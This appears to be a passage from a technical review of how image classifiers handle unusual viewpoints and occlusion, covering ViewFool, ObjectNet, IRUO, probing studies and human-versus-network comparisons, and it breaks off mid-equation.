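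In *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) developed a search for views that cause recognition errors, and it also works on real objects. The method first trains a neural radiance field on about 100 pictures of an object taken from known camera positions. This field is a small network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. To draw a realistic picture from a new camera position, a program follows a ray from the camera through each pixel and adds up the colours along it, giving more weight to dense points that nothing in front hides.

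A single bad view would be of limited use, because nobody can place a real camera at exactly the right spot and the generated picture differs a little from a photograph. Dong and colleagues therefore searched for a whole region of bad views. They looked for the probability distribution p over camera positions and angles that maximises

E_p[L(v)] + λ · H(p).

Here L(v) is the classifier's loss on the picture from view v, which is high when the classifier gives the true label little confidence, and E_p is the average over views drawn from p. The entropy H(p) is larger when the distribution is more spread out, and λ sets the weight given to entropy. If λ is 0, the distribution tends to shrink towards a single point. Raising λ from 0 to 0.01 increased the standard deviation of the yaw angle from 4.6 to 21.6 degrees, while ResNet-50's error rate on views drawn from the distribution fell only from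 92% to 89%. At each step, the program draws 50 views, runs the classifier on them and shifts p towards those with a high loss. It needs only the classifier's outputs, not its weights.

They first tested this on 100 computer models, with limits on the camera's movement meant to keep the objects recognisable to people. The error rates of ResNet-50 and of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, were as follows:

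| Views | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled views used to build the radiance fields | 19% | 21% |
| Random views within the permitted range | 54% | 48% |
| Views drawn from the distribution that the search found | 89% | 82% |
| The central view of that distribution | 98% | 92% |
| The same central view, drawn from the original model | 91% | 88% |

The first two rows are average-case results, and they show how strongly an average depends on the views included. The other rows come from a search. The 98% means that the search found a bad central view for 98 of the 100 objects, but the network could still be right from most ordinary positions. The last row is a few points lower because some errors depended on small flaws in the radiance field's pictures.

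Dong and colleagues then photographed eight real objects with a phone, ran the search, and filmed each object from around the predicted view. ResNet-50 mislabelled between 81% and 100% of the frames for seven of them, including a school bus and a pineapple. It correctly labelled every frame of the eighth, an orange, which looks much the same from all sides.

ImageNet-V is a test set of 10,000 pictures drawn from the viewpoint distributions that had fooled ResNet-50. The best of 40 classifiers, a large transformer, scored 49.85% on it, although most of the 40 scored between 70% and 80% on ordinary views of the same objects. The pictures were chosen to be difficult, so the scores don't represent accuracy on random views. They also aren't worst-case scores for the 39 classifiers other than ResNet-50, since a search aimed at each one would probably have found harder views. Later work, such as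 *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), trained networks on views found by such searches.

Searches of this kind may also favour views that give any observer little information. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) discusses accidental viewpoints, where the camera's angle hides an object's three-dimensional structure, as when a disc seen exactly edge-on looks like a bar. A tiny camera movement can then greatly change the picture, so some instability in a network's features is unavoidable. Limiting the camera's angle makes such views less likely but doesn't exclude them all.

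### Errors within the training range of views

Alcorn and colleagues suggested that different networks may fail on the same poses because the training photographs leave out most poses, or because the networks are fragile even on poses close to those in training. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (2021), Madan, Pfister and colleagues tested the second explanation by making every view equally common in training.

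The dataset contained about half a million rendered pictures of 11 kinds of object, with 40 three-dimensional models of each kind. A program sampled the camera's position, tilt and field of view, and the lighting, uniformly from fixed ranges. Every object had the same plain material and background, so a classifier could not use texture or scenery to identify it. The test pictures were sampled from the same ranges.

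A ResNet labelled 75% of the test pictures correctly and a vision transformer 58%. On new three-dimensional models of the same kinds, they scored 70% and 59%. Errors were spread evenly over the camera positions, including upside-down and other unusual views. This suggests that unusual poses are especially hard for ordinary networks because photographs rarely show them. Overall accuracy was still modest, so equal coverage of camera positions did not make the task easy.

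Madan and colleagues then searched for errors near pictures that a network had labelled correctly. Their program, CMA-Search, tries a batch of slightly different camera settings, moves towards those that bring the network closest to an error, and repeats, staying within the range used in training. For a small ResNet, it found errors near 71% of the starting pictures, moving the camera by an average of 1.83% of its range. For a vision transformer, it found errors near 85% of the pictures, with an average change of 1.34%. Changes in lighting alone produced errors for 42% of the ResNet's pictures.

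The ResNet was right on 75% of pictures, and the search found no nearby error for 29% of those, so only about 22% of all pictures were both correctly labelled and apparently safe from a small camera movement. But no network in this experiment had mastered the task, and a classifier that is wrong on a quarter of its ordinary test pictures is likely to have many errors close to its correct answers. Starting from a pretrained ResNet reduced the search's success rate from 71% to 58%, and a design that makes networks less sensitive to small shifts reduced it to 45%.

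The researchers also found that both a ResNet and CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, made errors after small simulated camera movements in ImageNet photographs. They note that they couldn't be sure these altered photographs still resembled the training data.

### Whether the features contain the pose

All these experiments judge a network by its final label. A wrong label may mean that the network's features did not encode the object's pose, or that they did but the last layers used this information poorly. To find out which, researchers use a method called probing. They freeze a trained network, take its features from a chosen layer, and either train a small classifier on them or compare them directly.

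A network that succeeds in such a test may still be unable to name the object from that angle. The ideal features for naming a chair would be the same from every side, but features that reveal its pose have to change as it turns.

In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) used a task from psychology, which is to tell whether two pictures show the same object from different angles or an object and its mirror image. They made 20,000 pairs for each version of the task and trained a small classifier on the features from every layer of four families of transformer. The families were a transformer trained on labelled photographs, CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3. The two DINO families learn from images without labels or captions.

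When the camera moved around a figure made of cubes without changing its elevation, every network had at least one layer that supported better-than-chance answers. The best layer was usually in the middle, and in most networks the information faded in the later layers. When the camera could move freely, only the largest DINOv3 network showed any ability, and only around its eighteenth layer. The paper's title therefore overstates the results. The network trained on labels did worst overall, perhaps because learning to give every view of a chair the same label encourages a network to discard the pose.

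Recognition instead needs features that stay similar when the camera moves. Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, using photographs of 15 kinds of object taken over a range of 90 degrees. They stored the features of small image patches from certain views, along with the kind of object each patch belonged to. They then labelled every patch of a new view using the 30 most similar stored patches. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions, averaged over the kinds of object and the background.

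DINOv3 scored 0.81 with four stored views and 0.77 with only one. A weaker network, TIPS, fell from 0.67 to 0.46. With a single stored view, the scores of all seven networks fell most at the first small changes of angle and less at larger ones. The best features still work well when the camera moves a quarter of the way around an object, but the test doesn't cover upside-down objects or views from below.

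*PoseBench* (2026), by Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian, is the broadest test, covering 31 networks and 125 objects. The researchers rendered each object at 162 known rotations, then ranked these renders by how similar their patch features were to those of another picture of the object. If the features reflect pose, the top-ranked renders should show nearly the same rotation as that picture. Among the top five, 7.7% were more than 90 degrees off when the other picture was also a render, compared with 44% when it was a photograph. The features therefore contain information about pose, but it is much harder to extract from photographs with clutter, uneven lighting and occlusion.

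As in the mental-rotation study, the middle layers were best for rendered pictures, and the final layer was almost never the best. For real photographs, the best layer usually came later. Size mattered little among the best networks. A DINOv3 network with 21 million weights did about as well on real photographs as a DINOv2 network with 1.1 billion.

The two studies disagree about masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures. Mason and colleagues found that these networks failed at every layer, while Yeasmin and colleagues found that one of them performed best on more individual objects than any other network did. The studies used different tasks and read the features differently. Mason and colleagues averaged all the patches of a picture into one vector, whereas Yeasmin and colleagues compared patches individually. Averaging may have blurred details that reveal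 the pose, so a failed probe doesn't prove that the network lacks information about it.

A successful probe can also mislead, because if objects shift within the picture as the camera moves, the probe may predict the viewing direction from their positions alone. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) describes a way to prevent this, using rendered scenes in which the centres of two spheres always fall on the same two pixels. It also tests the probe on camera positions not used to fit it.

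Information that a probe can recover may still have no effect on a model's answers. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026), a simple linear classifier identified which of nine angles a handwritten character had been rotated by within the picture plane. Its accuracy was 78% to 93%, depending on the network that supplied the features, against 11% for guessing. Vision-language models nevertheless failed to use this information. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) reports a similar gap for physical measurements. A linear readout recovered the pose of a hand with an average error of about 6 degrees. The model's text answers were less accurate, which the researchers attribute to how it learned to turn features into words. Further training of that pathway recovered part of the lost accuracy.

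## Photographs with natural occlusion and controlled viewpoints

Rendering allows exact control over an object's pose, but rendered images leave out much of what a camera records in an ordinary room, such as clutter, dim light or a hand holding the object. Two collections of real images help fill this gap. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects in deliberately varied poses, with little occlusion. Image Recognition Under Occlusion (IRUO) contains video frames in which other things often hide part of the object.

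### Household objects in assigned poses

In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to photograph objects in their own homes. For each photograph, the instructions specified one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three camera angles (from above, at 45 degrees or from the side) and one of 50 rotations spread over a sphere. Workers' phones showed an animated box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, turning from the usual pose to the assigned one. The box then stayed on the camera screen as a guide, and workers could match the rotation to within about 20 degrees. They saw no example of the object, because one might have steered them towards a typical chair or teapot.

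Nearly 6,000 workers submitted 95,824 images for ObjectNet, and the team kept 50,000, the same number as in the ImageNet test set. Almost a quarter of the submissions were photographs of screens, which the team discarded because they are very easy for networks to recognise. The images cover 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. ObjectNet is only for testing, and its licence forbids adjusting a network's weights on it.

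The team tested six classifiers trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018). On the 113 classes the two datasets share, accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, labelled only 29% of the ObjectNet images correctly. The later classifiers did better on both datasets, but the gap stayed about the same.

ObjectNet's licence forbids training on its images, but Barbu and colleagues made one exception and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of them. Its accuracy rose to 39% with eight images per class and to 50% with 64. They contrast this with 11 other image collections, where eight images per class added about 37 points, and conclude that the varied poses and settings make ObjectNet hard. The comparison is inexact, because ResNet-152 had already learned these 113 classes from ImageNet and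 so had less to gain. Still, 50% is low for a network that has seen 64 examples of each class from the same source.

### Why the drop doesn't measure viewpoint alone

Nearly every ObjectNet image differs from a typical ImageNet photograph in rotation, camera angle and background at once, and there is no matching image of the same object in its usual pose and place. The objects also differ, because people don't usually share photographs of household items such as dustpans. Some poses also introduce occlusion, because workers had to find their own way to keep an object at an odd angle, and some held it.

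Barbu and colleagues tried to separate these influences by comparing ResNet-152's accuracy under different settings. The best and worst settings differed by about 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for camera angles. But they ranked the settings separately within each class before averaging, which creates a gap even if the settings make no difference. A class has about 160 images, or 40 per room. At 29% accuracy, the standard error of the score for one room is

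√(0.29 × 0.71 / 40) ≈ 0.07.

The best and worst of four such scores differ by about two standard errors on average, so chance alone would produce a gap of well over 10 points between rooms, close to the 15 the team found. The same problem weakens their observation that accuracy mostly returns to ImageNet levels when they keep only the best settings.

Clutter is another possible cause, because a classifier may label the wrong object in a crowded kitchen. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, drew a box around the named object in all 18,574 images of the shared classes and ran six classifiers on the cropped images. Cropping raised their accuracy by 20 to 30 percentage points. For bananas, accuracy rose from 27% to 70%.

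Cropping probably has a smaller effect on the original result. Borji didn't have the original code, and his scores for uncropped images were lower than those of Barbu and colleagues. Cropping recovered only about 10 to 15 points relative to their published scores. He estimates that even a gain of 30 points would leave accuracy at least 15 points below accuracy on ImageNet.

Cropping removes clutter and makes the object larger, but it doesn't change the pose. The remaining gap still combines the effects of pose, unusual objects, poor lighting and faulty labels. Borji found mislabelled images, images in which hands hid most of a sock or shovel, and classes that are hard to tell apart, such as bath towels and dishrags. These problems limit how high any network can score, but they can't explain most of the original drop, since people named the objects correctly about 95% of the time in a small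 pilot study.

### Recent ObjectNet scores

Networks have since recovered most of the lost accuracy. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 88.2% accuracy on the 113 shared classes for the largest version of a network developed at Meta. SigLIP 2, a similar network, scored 88.0%. Both learned from billions of captioned images. To classify an image, they compare its features with those of each class name and choose the closest match, so they need no labelled examples of the classes. Meta's network scored 85.4% on ImageNet. The two collections have different classes, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but there is clearly no longer a gap of 40 points.

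The 113-class score can still overstate a network's ability. Bolya and colleagues point out that it covers only classes that are also in ImageNet, so it favors networks that suit ImageNet particularly well. On all 313 classes, Perception Encoder's accuracy was 79.0% and SigLIP 2's was 78.1%. The smallest Perception Encoder's accuracy fell further, from 71.9% on the 113 classes to 58.3% on all 313. Part of the drop may come from the longer list of labels, which has more near-synonyms.

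The higher scores don't isolate viewpoint any better than the old ones did, because a network can improve on ObjectNet without getting better at recognising objects in unusual poses. While developing their training method, Bolya and colleagues added heavier random cropping, changes of brightness and colour, and mirror images. This raised the ObjectNet score by 2.4 points, although none of these changes shows an object from a new side.

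### Natural occlusion in video frames

The most useful evidence on occlusion comes from Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*. They built the IRUO dataset from videos in which annotators had already graded each object as having no occlusion, some occlusion (up to half hidden) or severe occlusion (more than half hidden). They cropped the frames around individual objects, which gave them about 88,000 images in 23 classes, including people, parrots, tigers and airplanes. They split the images by video so that the same individual object would not appear in both training and testing.

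All the networks had already been trained on ImageNet. Kassaw and colleagues then trained them further (fine-tuned them) on only the unoccluded IRUO images, so the test measures how well a network recognizes occluded objects after learning the 23 classes from complete views. Earlier work had suggested that training on occluded images didn't help.

Twenty people each labelled 200 images from a set of 552, with eight images per class at each level of occlusion. They chose labels through a series of menus that led from broad groups to specific classes, so they didn't have to remember all 23. The researchers left out small and blurry images, and they excluded the two participants who did much worse than others on the same images. Accuracy on the 552 images was as follows:

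| | No occlusion | Some occlusion | Severe occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin-B with Mixup | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% |
| CompositionalNet | 67.9% | 54.3% | 44.0% |

Swin-B is a transformer from 2021 that computes attention within small windows of the image, and Mixup is a training method that blends pairs of images and their labels. Under severe occlusion, Swin-B was 2.8 percentage points behind people, or about five of the 184 images at each occlusion level. The gap stayed about the same when the researchers counted parrots and poultry as birds, so it isn't due to people confusing similar classes.

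The small gap applies only to clear and fairly large images. On the full test set of 26,400 images, Swin-B with Mixup scored 89.4% without occlusion, 76.0% with some and 59.7% with severe occlusion. The drop from no occlusion to severe occlusion was 30 points, compared with 17 on the smaller set. The full set includes small and blurry images and doesn't weight the classes equally. Nobody measured human accuracy on it, so people may have a larger lead on the images that were hardest for Swin-B.

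Kassaw and colleagues tested 14 combinations of network and training method. On the full test set, all of them lost 29 to 35 percentage points of accuracy between no occlusion and severe occlusion. A network's accuracy on unoccluded objects therefore largely predicted its accuracy on occluded ones, and no network had a clear advantage specific to occlusion. The losses were less even as a proportion of original accuracy, of which Swin-B with Mixup kept two-thirds and CompositionalNet just under half.

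CompositionalNet's last place is surprising, because its designers built it to separate an object's features from those of an occluder, and it had beaten ordinary convolutional networks in earlier tests on vehicles. Kassaw and colleagues suspect that it performs poorly with the greater variety of scenes and classes in IRUO. It was also the least accurate network on unoccluded images, so occlusion explains only part of its poor result.

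Results on IRUO could make occlusion look less harmful than it is, because animals often hide others of the same kind and the collection doesn't mark these cases. If one parrot stands in front of another, a network that labels the front parrot gets credit for recognising the hidden one.

### Real and artificial occluders compared

Photographs with natural occlusion take a lot of work to collect and grade, so Kassaw and colleagues also tested whether the networks would rank in the same order with artificial occluders. They covered parts of the unoccluded images with white, black, noisy or zebra-striped boxes, or with objects cut from COCO photographs. Including natural occlusion, they had six rankings of the 14 combinations of network and training at each occlusion level.

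They compared the rankings with the Friedman test. If r̄_j is the average rank of network j, the statistic is

Q = 12n / (k(k + 1)) · Σ_j (r̄_j − (k + 1)/2)²,

with n = 6 rankings and k = 14 networks. If the rankings were random, most networks would have an average rank near 7.5 and Q would be small. Perfect agreement would give 78. The actual values were 71.0 for some occlusion and 65.5 for severe occlusion, and the probability of values this high by chance is below one in a hundred million.

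The rankings agree far more than they would by chance. But five of the six come from artificial occluders, so a high Q mostly reflects agreement among those five. The ranking under natural occlusion can differ from them. For example, ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, ranked eighth with some natural occlusion and last with every kind of artificial occluder.

Artificial occluders also caused fewer errors in the best networks. With up to half of the object hidden, Swin-B with Mixup scored 76% on natural occlusion and 86% to 88% on the artificial kinds. With more than half hidden, it scored 60% on natural occlusion and 73% to 79% on the artificial kinds. However, the underlying images differed, and frames with natural occlusion may be more crowded or show smaller objects, so the occluders may not explain the whole difference. Artificial tests are reasonable for choosing between two very different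 networks, but they poorly predict how often either will fail in a crowded scene.

### Fences, leaves and other diffuse occluders

People outperform Swin-B more clearly under diffuse occlusion, where many small or thin things cover the object but leave parts visible through the gaps. Kassaw and colleagues compared solid grey boxes with grey grids and slanted lines that hid similar amounts of the object. Swin-B did about as well as people when boxes hid most of the object, but clearly worse than people with grids and lines. The researchers estimated the difference between solid and diffuse occluders at about 9 points at the highest coverage.

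A second experiment used images covered with regular patterns of grey squares. Squares of 4 pixels or less reduced Swin-B's accuracy relative to human accuracy more than squares of 8 or 16 pixels did, even though the total covered area was the same. Each experiment had only five human participants, who labelled 50 images each. Because all the occluders were artificial, the results only suggest that real fences and foliage would cause similar trouble.

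Kassaw and colleagues think the cause may be the way transformers divide an image into patches. Suppose a grey checkerboard covers half of an image. If its squares are 16 pixels wide and line up with 16-pixel patches, half of the patches are clean. If the squares are one pixel wide, every patch is half grey. But Swin-B's patches are only 4 pixels wide, and squares of that size still caused disproportionate harm. Unless the squares were misaligned with the patches, mixing grey and clean pixels within patches can't be the whole explanation.

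### Transformers against convolutional networks

Transformers owe much of their reputation for handling occlusion to an experiment with blank patches. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) divided ImageNet photographs into 196 squares and set every pixel in some of them to zero. With a random half of the squares blank, the transformer DeiT-S classified 70% of the photographs correctly. ResNet-50, a network of about the same size, classified 0.1% correctly, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. A larger transformer, DeiT-B, still scored 37% with 90% of the squares blank.

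Naseer and colleagues attribute this to self-attention, which lets each layer adjust how much weight it gives each patch. In the deeper layers of DeiT-B, most of the weight went to the patches that remained visible. Its final features also changed little when half of a photograph was blanked out. Their correlation with the features of the intact photograph was 0.77, compared with 0.13 for ResNet-50. When the researchers shuffled the patches, the transformers again kept more of their accuracy than the convolutional networks. They conclude that the transformers don't rely on each patch's position to fill in what is missing.

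The blank squares are unusually easy for a transformer to handle because they match its patches exactly, leaving each patch either intact or empty. A convolutional network slides its filters across the squares' borders, where they respond to dozens of sharp edges unrelated to the object. ResNet-50 scored 58.7% on IRUO images with more than half of the object hidden, although that test had only 23 classes. Its collapse to 0.1% therefore probably reflects the grid of black squares, not how well it handles missing parts. Transformers such as DeiT are also typically trained on heavily altered images, which may have contributed to the difference.

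van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, made a more even comparison. They used two versions of CLIP, one with a convolutional network and one with the transformer ViT-B/16, to classify photographs of 18 kinds of military vehicle. Both versions labelled 34.8% of the unoccluded photographs correctly. The researchers then covered between 0% and 100% of each photograph with grey shapes, in steps of 5%, and summarised the results as a normalised area under the accuracy curve:

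NAUC = (1 / A_0) · (1/20) · Σ (A_i + A_(i+1)) / 2.

A_0 is the accuracy without occlusion, A_i is the accuracy after i steps, and the sum runs over the 20 intervals between steps. A network that kept its full accuracy throughout would score 100%.

| Occluder | Convolutional CLIP | CLIP with ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated snow | 38.2% | 60.0% |
| Simulated rain | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| Randomly blank grid cells | 48.9% | 64.5% |
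| Six vertical bars | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| One cover sliding across | 72.2% | 74.8% |

The transformer led the convolutional network by about 22 NAUC points on snow and rain, where small spots or thin streaks were scattered over the photograph. The two were nearly equal with a single large cover. Multiplying NAUC by 34.8% gives an average accuracy under snow of about 21% for the transformer and 13% for the convolutional network. These accuracies are low, and the test set has only about 30 photographs per class, but the transformer's lead is consistent across snow and rain.

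NAUC can also fall even when a network improves. Van Woerden and colleagues retrained only the final classifier of another CLIP-style network on their vehicles. The network's accuracy without occlusion rose from 55.6% to 88.0%, and its average accuracy under snow rose from about 30% to 32%. Its NAUC under snow fell from 54% to 36% because the retrained network lost a larger share of its accuracy.

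Scattered occluders remained harder than solid ones even for the strongest network in the study, the largest Perception Encoder. It scored 88.5% on unoccluded vehicles. Its NAUC was 71% for snow and 69% for rain, compared with 79% for the sliding cover and 84% for the bars. This agrees with the IRUO experiments on diffuse occlusion. Transformers handle diffuse occlusion better than convolutional networks, but it still lowers their accuracy more than a solid cover of the same area does.

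The advantage of transformers is less certain under natural occlusion. Swin-B was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on IRUO, but it was also far more accurate when nothing hid the object. ViT-B gives a fairer comparison because it and ResNet-50 started from nearly the same accuracy on the full test set:

| Network | No occlusion | Some occlusion | Severe occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 80.0% | 65.9% | 47.7% |
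| ResNet-50 | 79.3% | 65.1% | 46.8% |

ViT-B and ResNet-50 lost almost exactly the same amount of accuracy under natural occlusion, so self-attention alone doesn't protect a network against it, at least after this kind of training. When plain black boxes covered the objects, ViT-B did much worse than ResNet-50, which conflicts with what Naseer and colleagues found for blank patches. Fine-tuning on a fairly small set of complete objects may have made ViT-B more fragile, but nobody has tested this.

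### Blank patches and occluders with an identity

A blank patch, like the grey square that Zeiler and Fergus slid over the pomeranian, removes evidence about the object but adds very little evidence for any other label. Blank patches also all look the same, so a network should easily learn to give them little weight. When a guitar is in front of a monkey, its strings, neck and curved body all produce strong features, which the network has to separate from the monkey's.

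Blanking random patches also tends to leave a little of every part visible. When half the patches are missing at random, some of the monkey's face probably remains, whereas a single solid occluder of the same area can hide the whole face.

The striped boxes in the experiments by Kassaw and colleagues come close to directly testing whether the occluder's identity matters. The researchers placed them by the same random procedure as the white boxes, so the main difference was the pattern. When more than half of the object was hidden, the convolutional network ResNeXt-50 scored 55% with white boxes and 27% with striped ones. DeiT-B fell from 73% to 36%. The stripes probably counted as evidence for "zebra", one of the 23 classes, although the published scores don't show which wrong labels the networks gave. Swin-B showed no such drop, scoring 72% with white boxes and 76% with striped ones.

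Objects cut from COCO photographs had a weaker effect. With up to half of the object hidden, ResNet-50's accuracy was 74% with white boxes and 59% with the cut-outs, while DeiT-B's fell only from 85% to 84%. The cut-outs were always placed near the middle of the image, so they may also have hidden more important parts of the object than the boxes did. Occluders seem to do the most harm when they resemble something the network has a label for, and the harm varies widely even among transformers.

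## Comparisons with human observers

Kassaw and colleagues point out that even the best possible network might lose accuracy under occlusion. Human scores on the same pictures therefore serve as a standard of comparison, but they depend on how long people look at the picture and how they give their answers.

### Rotated objects at three viewing times

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison for viewpoint in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They used three-dimensional models of 51 kinds of object, including a cannon and a canoe, and rendered each without a background, upright and in 180 random rotations. They ran the rotated pictures through Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, the classifier that had done best on unusual poses in Abbas and Deny's tests. For each object, they kept one rotated picture that EfficientNet had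 labelled correctly and one that it had labelled incorrectly. EfficientNet made no errors on six of the objects, so the final set had 147 pictures: 51 upright, 51 rotated and labelled correctly, and 45 rotated and labelled incorrectly.

Each picture came with two labels to choose from, one of them correct. If EfficientNet had mislabelled the picture, the other label was EfficientNet's wrong answer. Otherwise, it was usually the model's second choice.

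Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds, and another twelve saw it for 150 milliseconds. A flickering coloured checkerboard, called a mask, immediately followed to interrupt the brain's processing of the picture, and then the two labels appeared. Afterwards everyone saw the same pictures again without a mask or a time limit, and took two seconds on average to answer. The researchers also tested five large image classifiers, taking whichever of the two labels scored higher as the network's answer.

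| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |

Guessing alone would score 50%, so these figures understate the differences. If an observer recognises a share r of the pictures and guesses on the rest, the accuracy is a = r + (1 − r)/2, so r = 2a − 1. By this rough estimate, people recognised 98% of the rotated objects with unlimited time, 77% at 150 milliseconds and 40% at 40 milliseconds, while the networks recognised 34%.

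The artificial look of the pictures doesn't explain the networks' errors. When the researchers turned the objects by only 10 degrees, the five networks scored between 91% and 100%.

Ollikka and colleagues also tested seven vision-language models, most of them from 2024, and their scores on rotated objects varied widely:

| Model | Rotated |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 45.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.5% |
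| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 79.7% |
| SigLIP | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 97.7% |

Claude 3 Opus could score below 50% because the researchers counted any answer other than the two labels as wrong. The two Gemini models came close to people with unlimited time, but nobody outside Google knows why. Their training data may have included more rotated objects, or even the objects used in the test, since three-dimensional models of them were available online. Later tests cover newer models.

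### How the choice of pictures affects the gap

Nearly half of the rotated pictures were in the set because EfficientNet had failed on them, which puts other networks at a disadvantage. To check how much this mattered, Ollikka and colleagues looked separately at the rotated pictures that EfficientNet had labelled correctly. People were right on nearly all of these, while the five networks averaged 80.0% and the best scored 82%. On the pictures that EfficientNet had got wrong, the five networks averaged 54.2%, hardly better than guessing.

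The check confirms that there is a gap, but its size is still uncertain, because pictures that one network got right are probably easier than average for other networks. Ollikka and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that EfficientNet fails on 14.5% of random poses. If the two groups of pictures were mixed in that proportion, the five networks would average

0.855 × 80.0% + 0.145 × 54.2% ≈ 76%.

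That would put them about 23 points behind people with unlimited time, compared with 32 points on the pictures actually used.

### Whether people and networks make the same errors

With 40 milliseconds of viewing time, people scored about the same on rotated objects as the five networks. People given so little time may recognize objects much as a network does, in a single pass from image to label. If so, people and networks should also fail on the same images.

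Researchers measure this with error consistency, which applies a statistic called Cohen's kappa to whether each answer is right or wrong. Two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, they will agree by chance on a share

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

of the pictures. If c_obs is the share on which they actually agree, then

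κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Suppose a person and a network each label 70 of 100 pictures correctly. Chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If both are right on 60 pictures and both wrong on 20, they agree on 80, and κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / 0.42 ≈ 0.52. A κ of 0 means they agree no more than chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means they fail on the same pictures. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two observers are equally accurate, κ equals the share of answers one would have to copy from the other to produce the observed agreement.

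When accuracies differ, κ can be low even if the errors overlap as much as possible. For example, if a person is right on 99 of 100 pictures, a network is right on 67, and the person's only error is also one of the network's, κ is just 0.04. Comparing the networks with people who had unlimited time would therefore have shown little about their errors. Ollikka and colleagues sensibly used the 40-millisecond group, whose accuracy was close to that of the networks.

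The five networks' errors were significantly more consistent with one another's than with people's. Likewise, the other networks did about 26 points worse on the pictures that EfficientNet had failed on than on the rotated pictures it had got right, while people did about equally well on both.

In one picture, the networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, probably because of its thin legs, while most people chose correctly. In others, people given only 40 milliseconds struggled to tell a jellyfish from a lampshade, but the networks did not. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that hurried people rely on an object's overall structure, while networks rely on its details. They base this interpretation on selected examples and say a proper test would have to vary texture and structure separately.

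The reported p-value of 0.0004 overstates the evidence that people and networks err differently. The test compared 10 pairs of networks with 20 pairings of a network and a group of people, as if all 30 were independent, although each network appears in several. Each comparison also uses only 96 rotated pictures. Klein and colleagues calculate that even with 400 pictures, the 95% confidence interval for κ is about 0.2 wide, and they recommend at least 1,000. People who recognise only 40% of the objects must also guess often, and guesses match other observers' errors only by chance.

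In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how people and networks group visual elements, agreement between pairs of people ranged from κ = 0.150 to 0.812, so there is no single human pattern for a network to match. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes some of the low consistency between people and networks in earlier work to differences in accuracy, and the very high consistency among networks to biases in how researchers turned the networks' features into decisions. Still, when Klein and colleagues recalculated the results of a large earlier comparison on distorted photographs, they confirmed its main conclusion that people were more consistent with one another than networks were with people. Many of the differences between individual networks were too small to be reliable.

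### Partly visible objects and brain recordings

Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, studied recognition of occluded objects using tests of human accuracy, brain recordings and network models. They showed 21 people pictures of animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles in which only randomly placed patches of the object were visible. Each picture appeared for 25 to 150 milliseconds, and participants chose one of the five categories, so guessing would score 20%. Participants were right 80% of the time when about 35% of the object was visible, and 59% when about 10% was.

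In a separate experiment, people did better when a black surface covered parts of the object than when those parts were removed. A visible occluder apparently helps people interpret the fragments.

In half the conditions, a noise pattern followed the picture as a mask. The mask hardly affected recognition of whole objects, except at the shortest viewing times, but it greatly reduced accuracy on partly visible ones. This suggests that the brain needs more time to recognise an object from fragments and that the mask interrupts the process.

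The brain recordings came from an earlier study of people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains. Responses that distinguished between categories appeared about 50 milliseconds later for partly visible objects than for whole ones. The delay also varied between pictures of the same object. In one example, the response peaked at 206 milliseconds for one set of visible fragments and at 248 for another.

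Tang and colleagues then showed the same pictures, with masks, to another 33 people. The mask impaired recognition more for pictures that had produced later brain responses, with a correlation of 0.37. This fits the idea that the mask interrupts extra processing, but the correlation is modest, comes from only two electrodes and combines data from different people.

One study compared people with AlexNet and several later convolutional networks. For each network, a simple classifier was trained on the network's features for whole objects and tested on partly visible ones. All the networks did worse than people when less than 40% of the object was visible.

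These networks are feedforward, meaning that signals pass through the layers once, from the image to the label. The brain also has recurrent connections, which carry signals back to earlier areas or sideways within an area. Tang and colleagues imitated the sideways kind by adding a Hopfield network, a form of memory, to one of AlexNet's last layers. If h_t is the list of 4,096 feature values after t steps, the next step is

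h_(t+1) = s(W · h_t),

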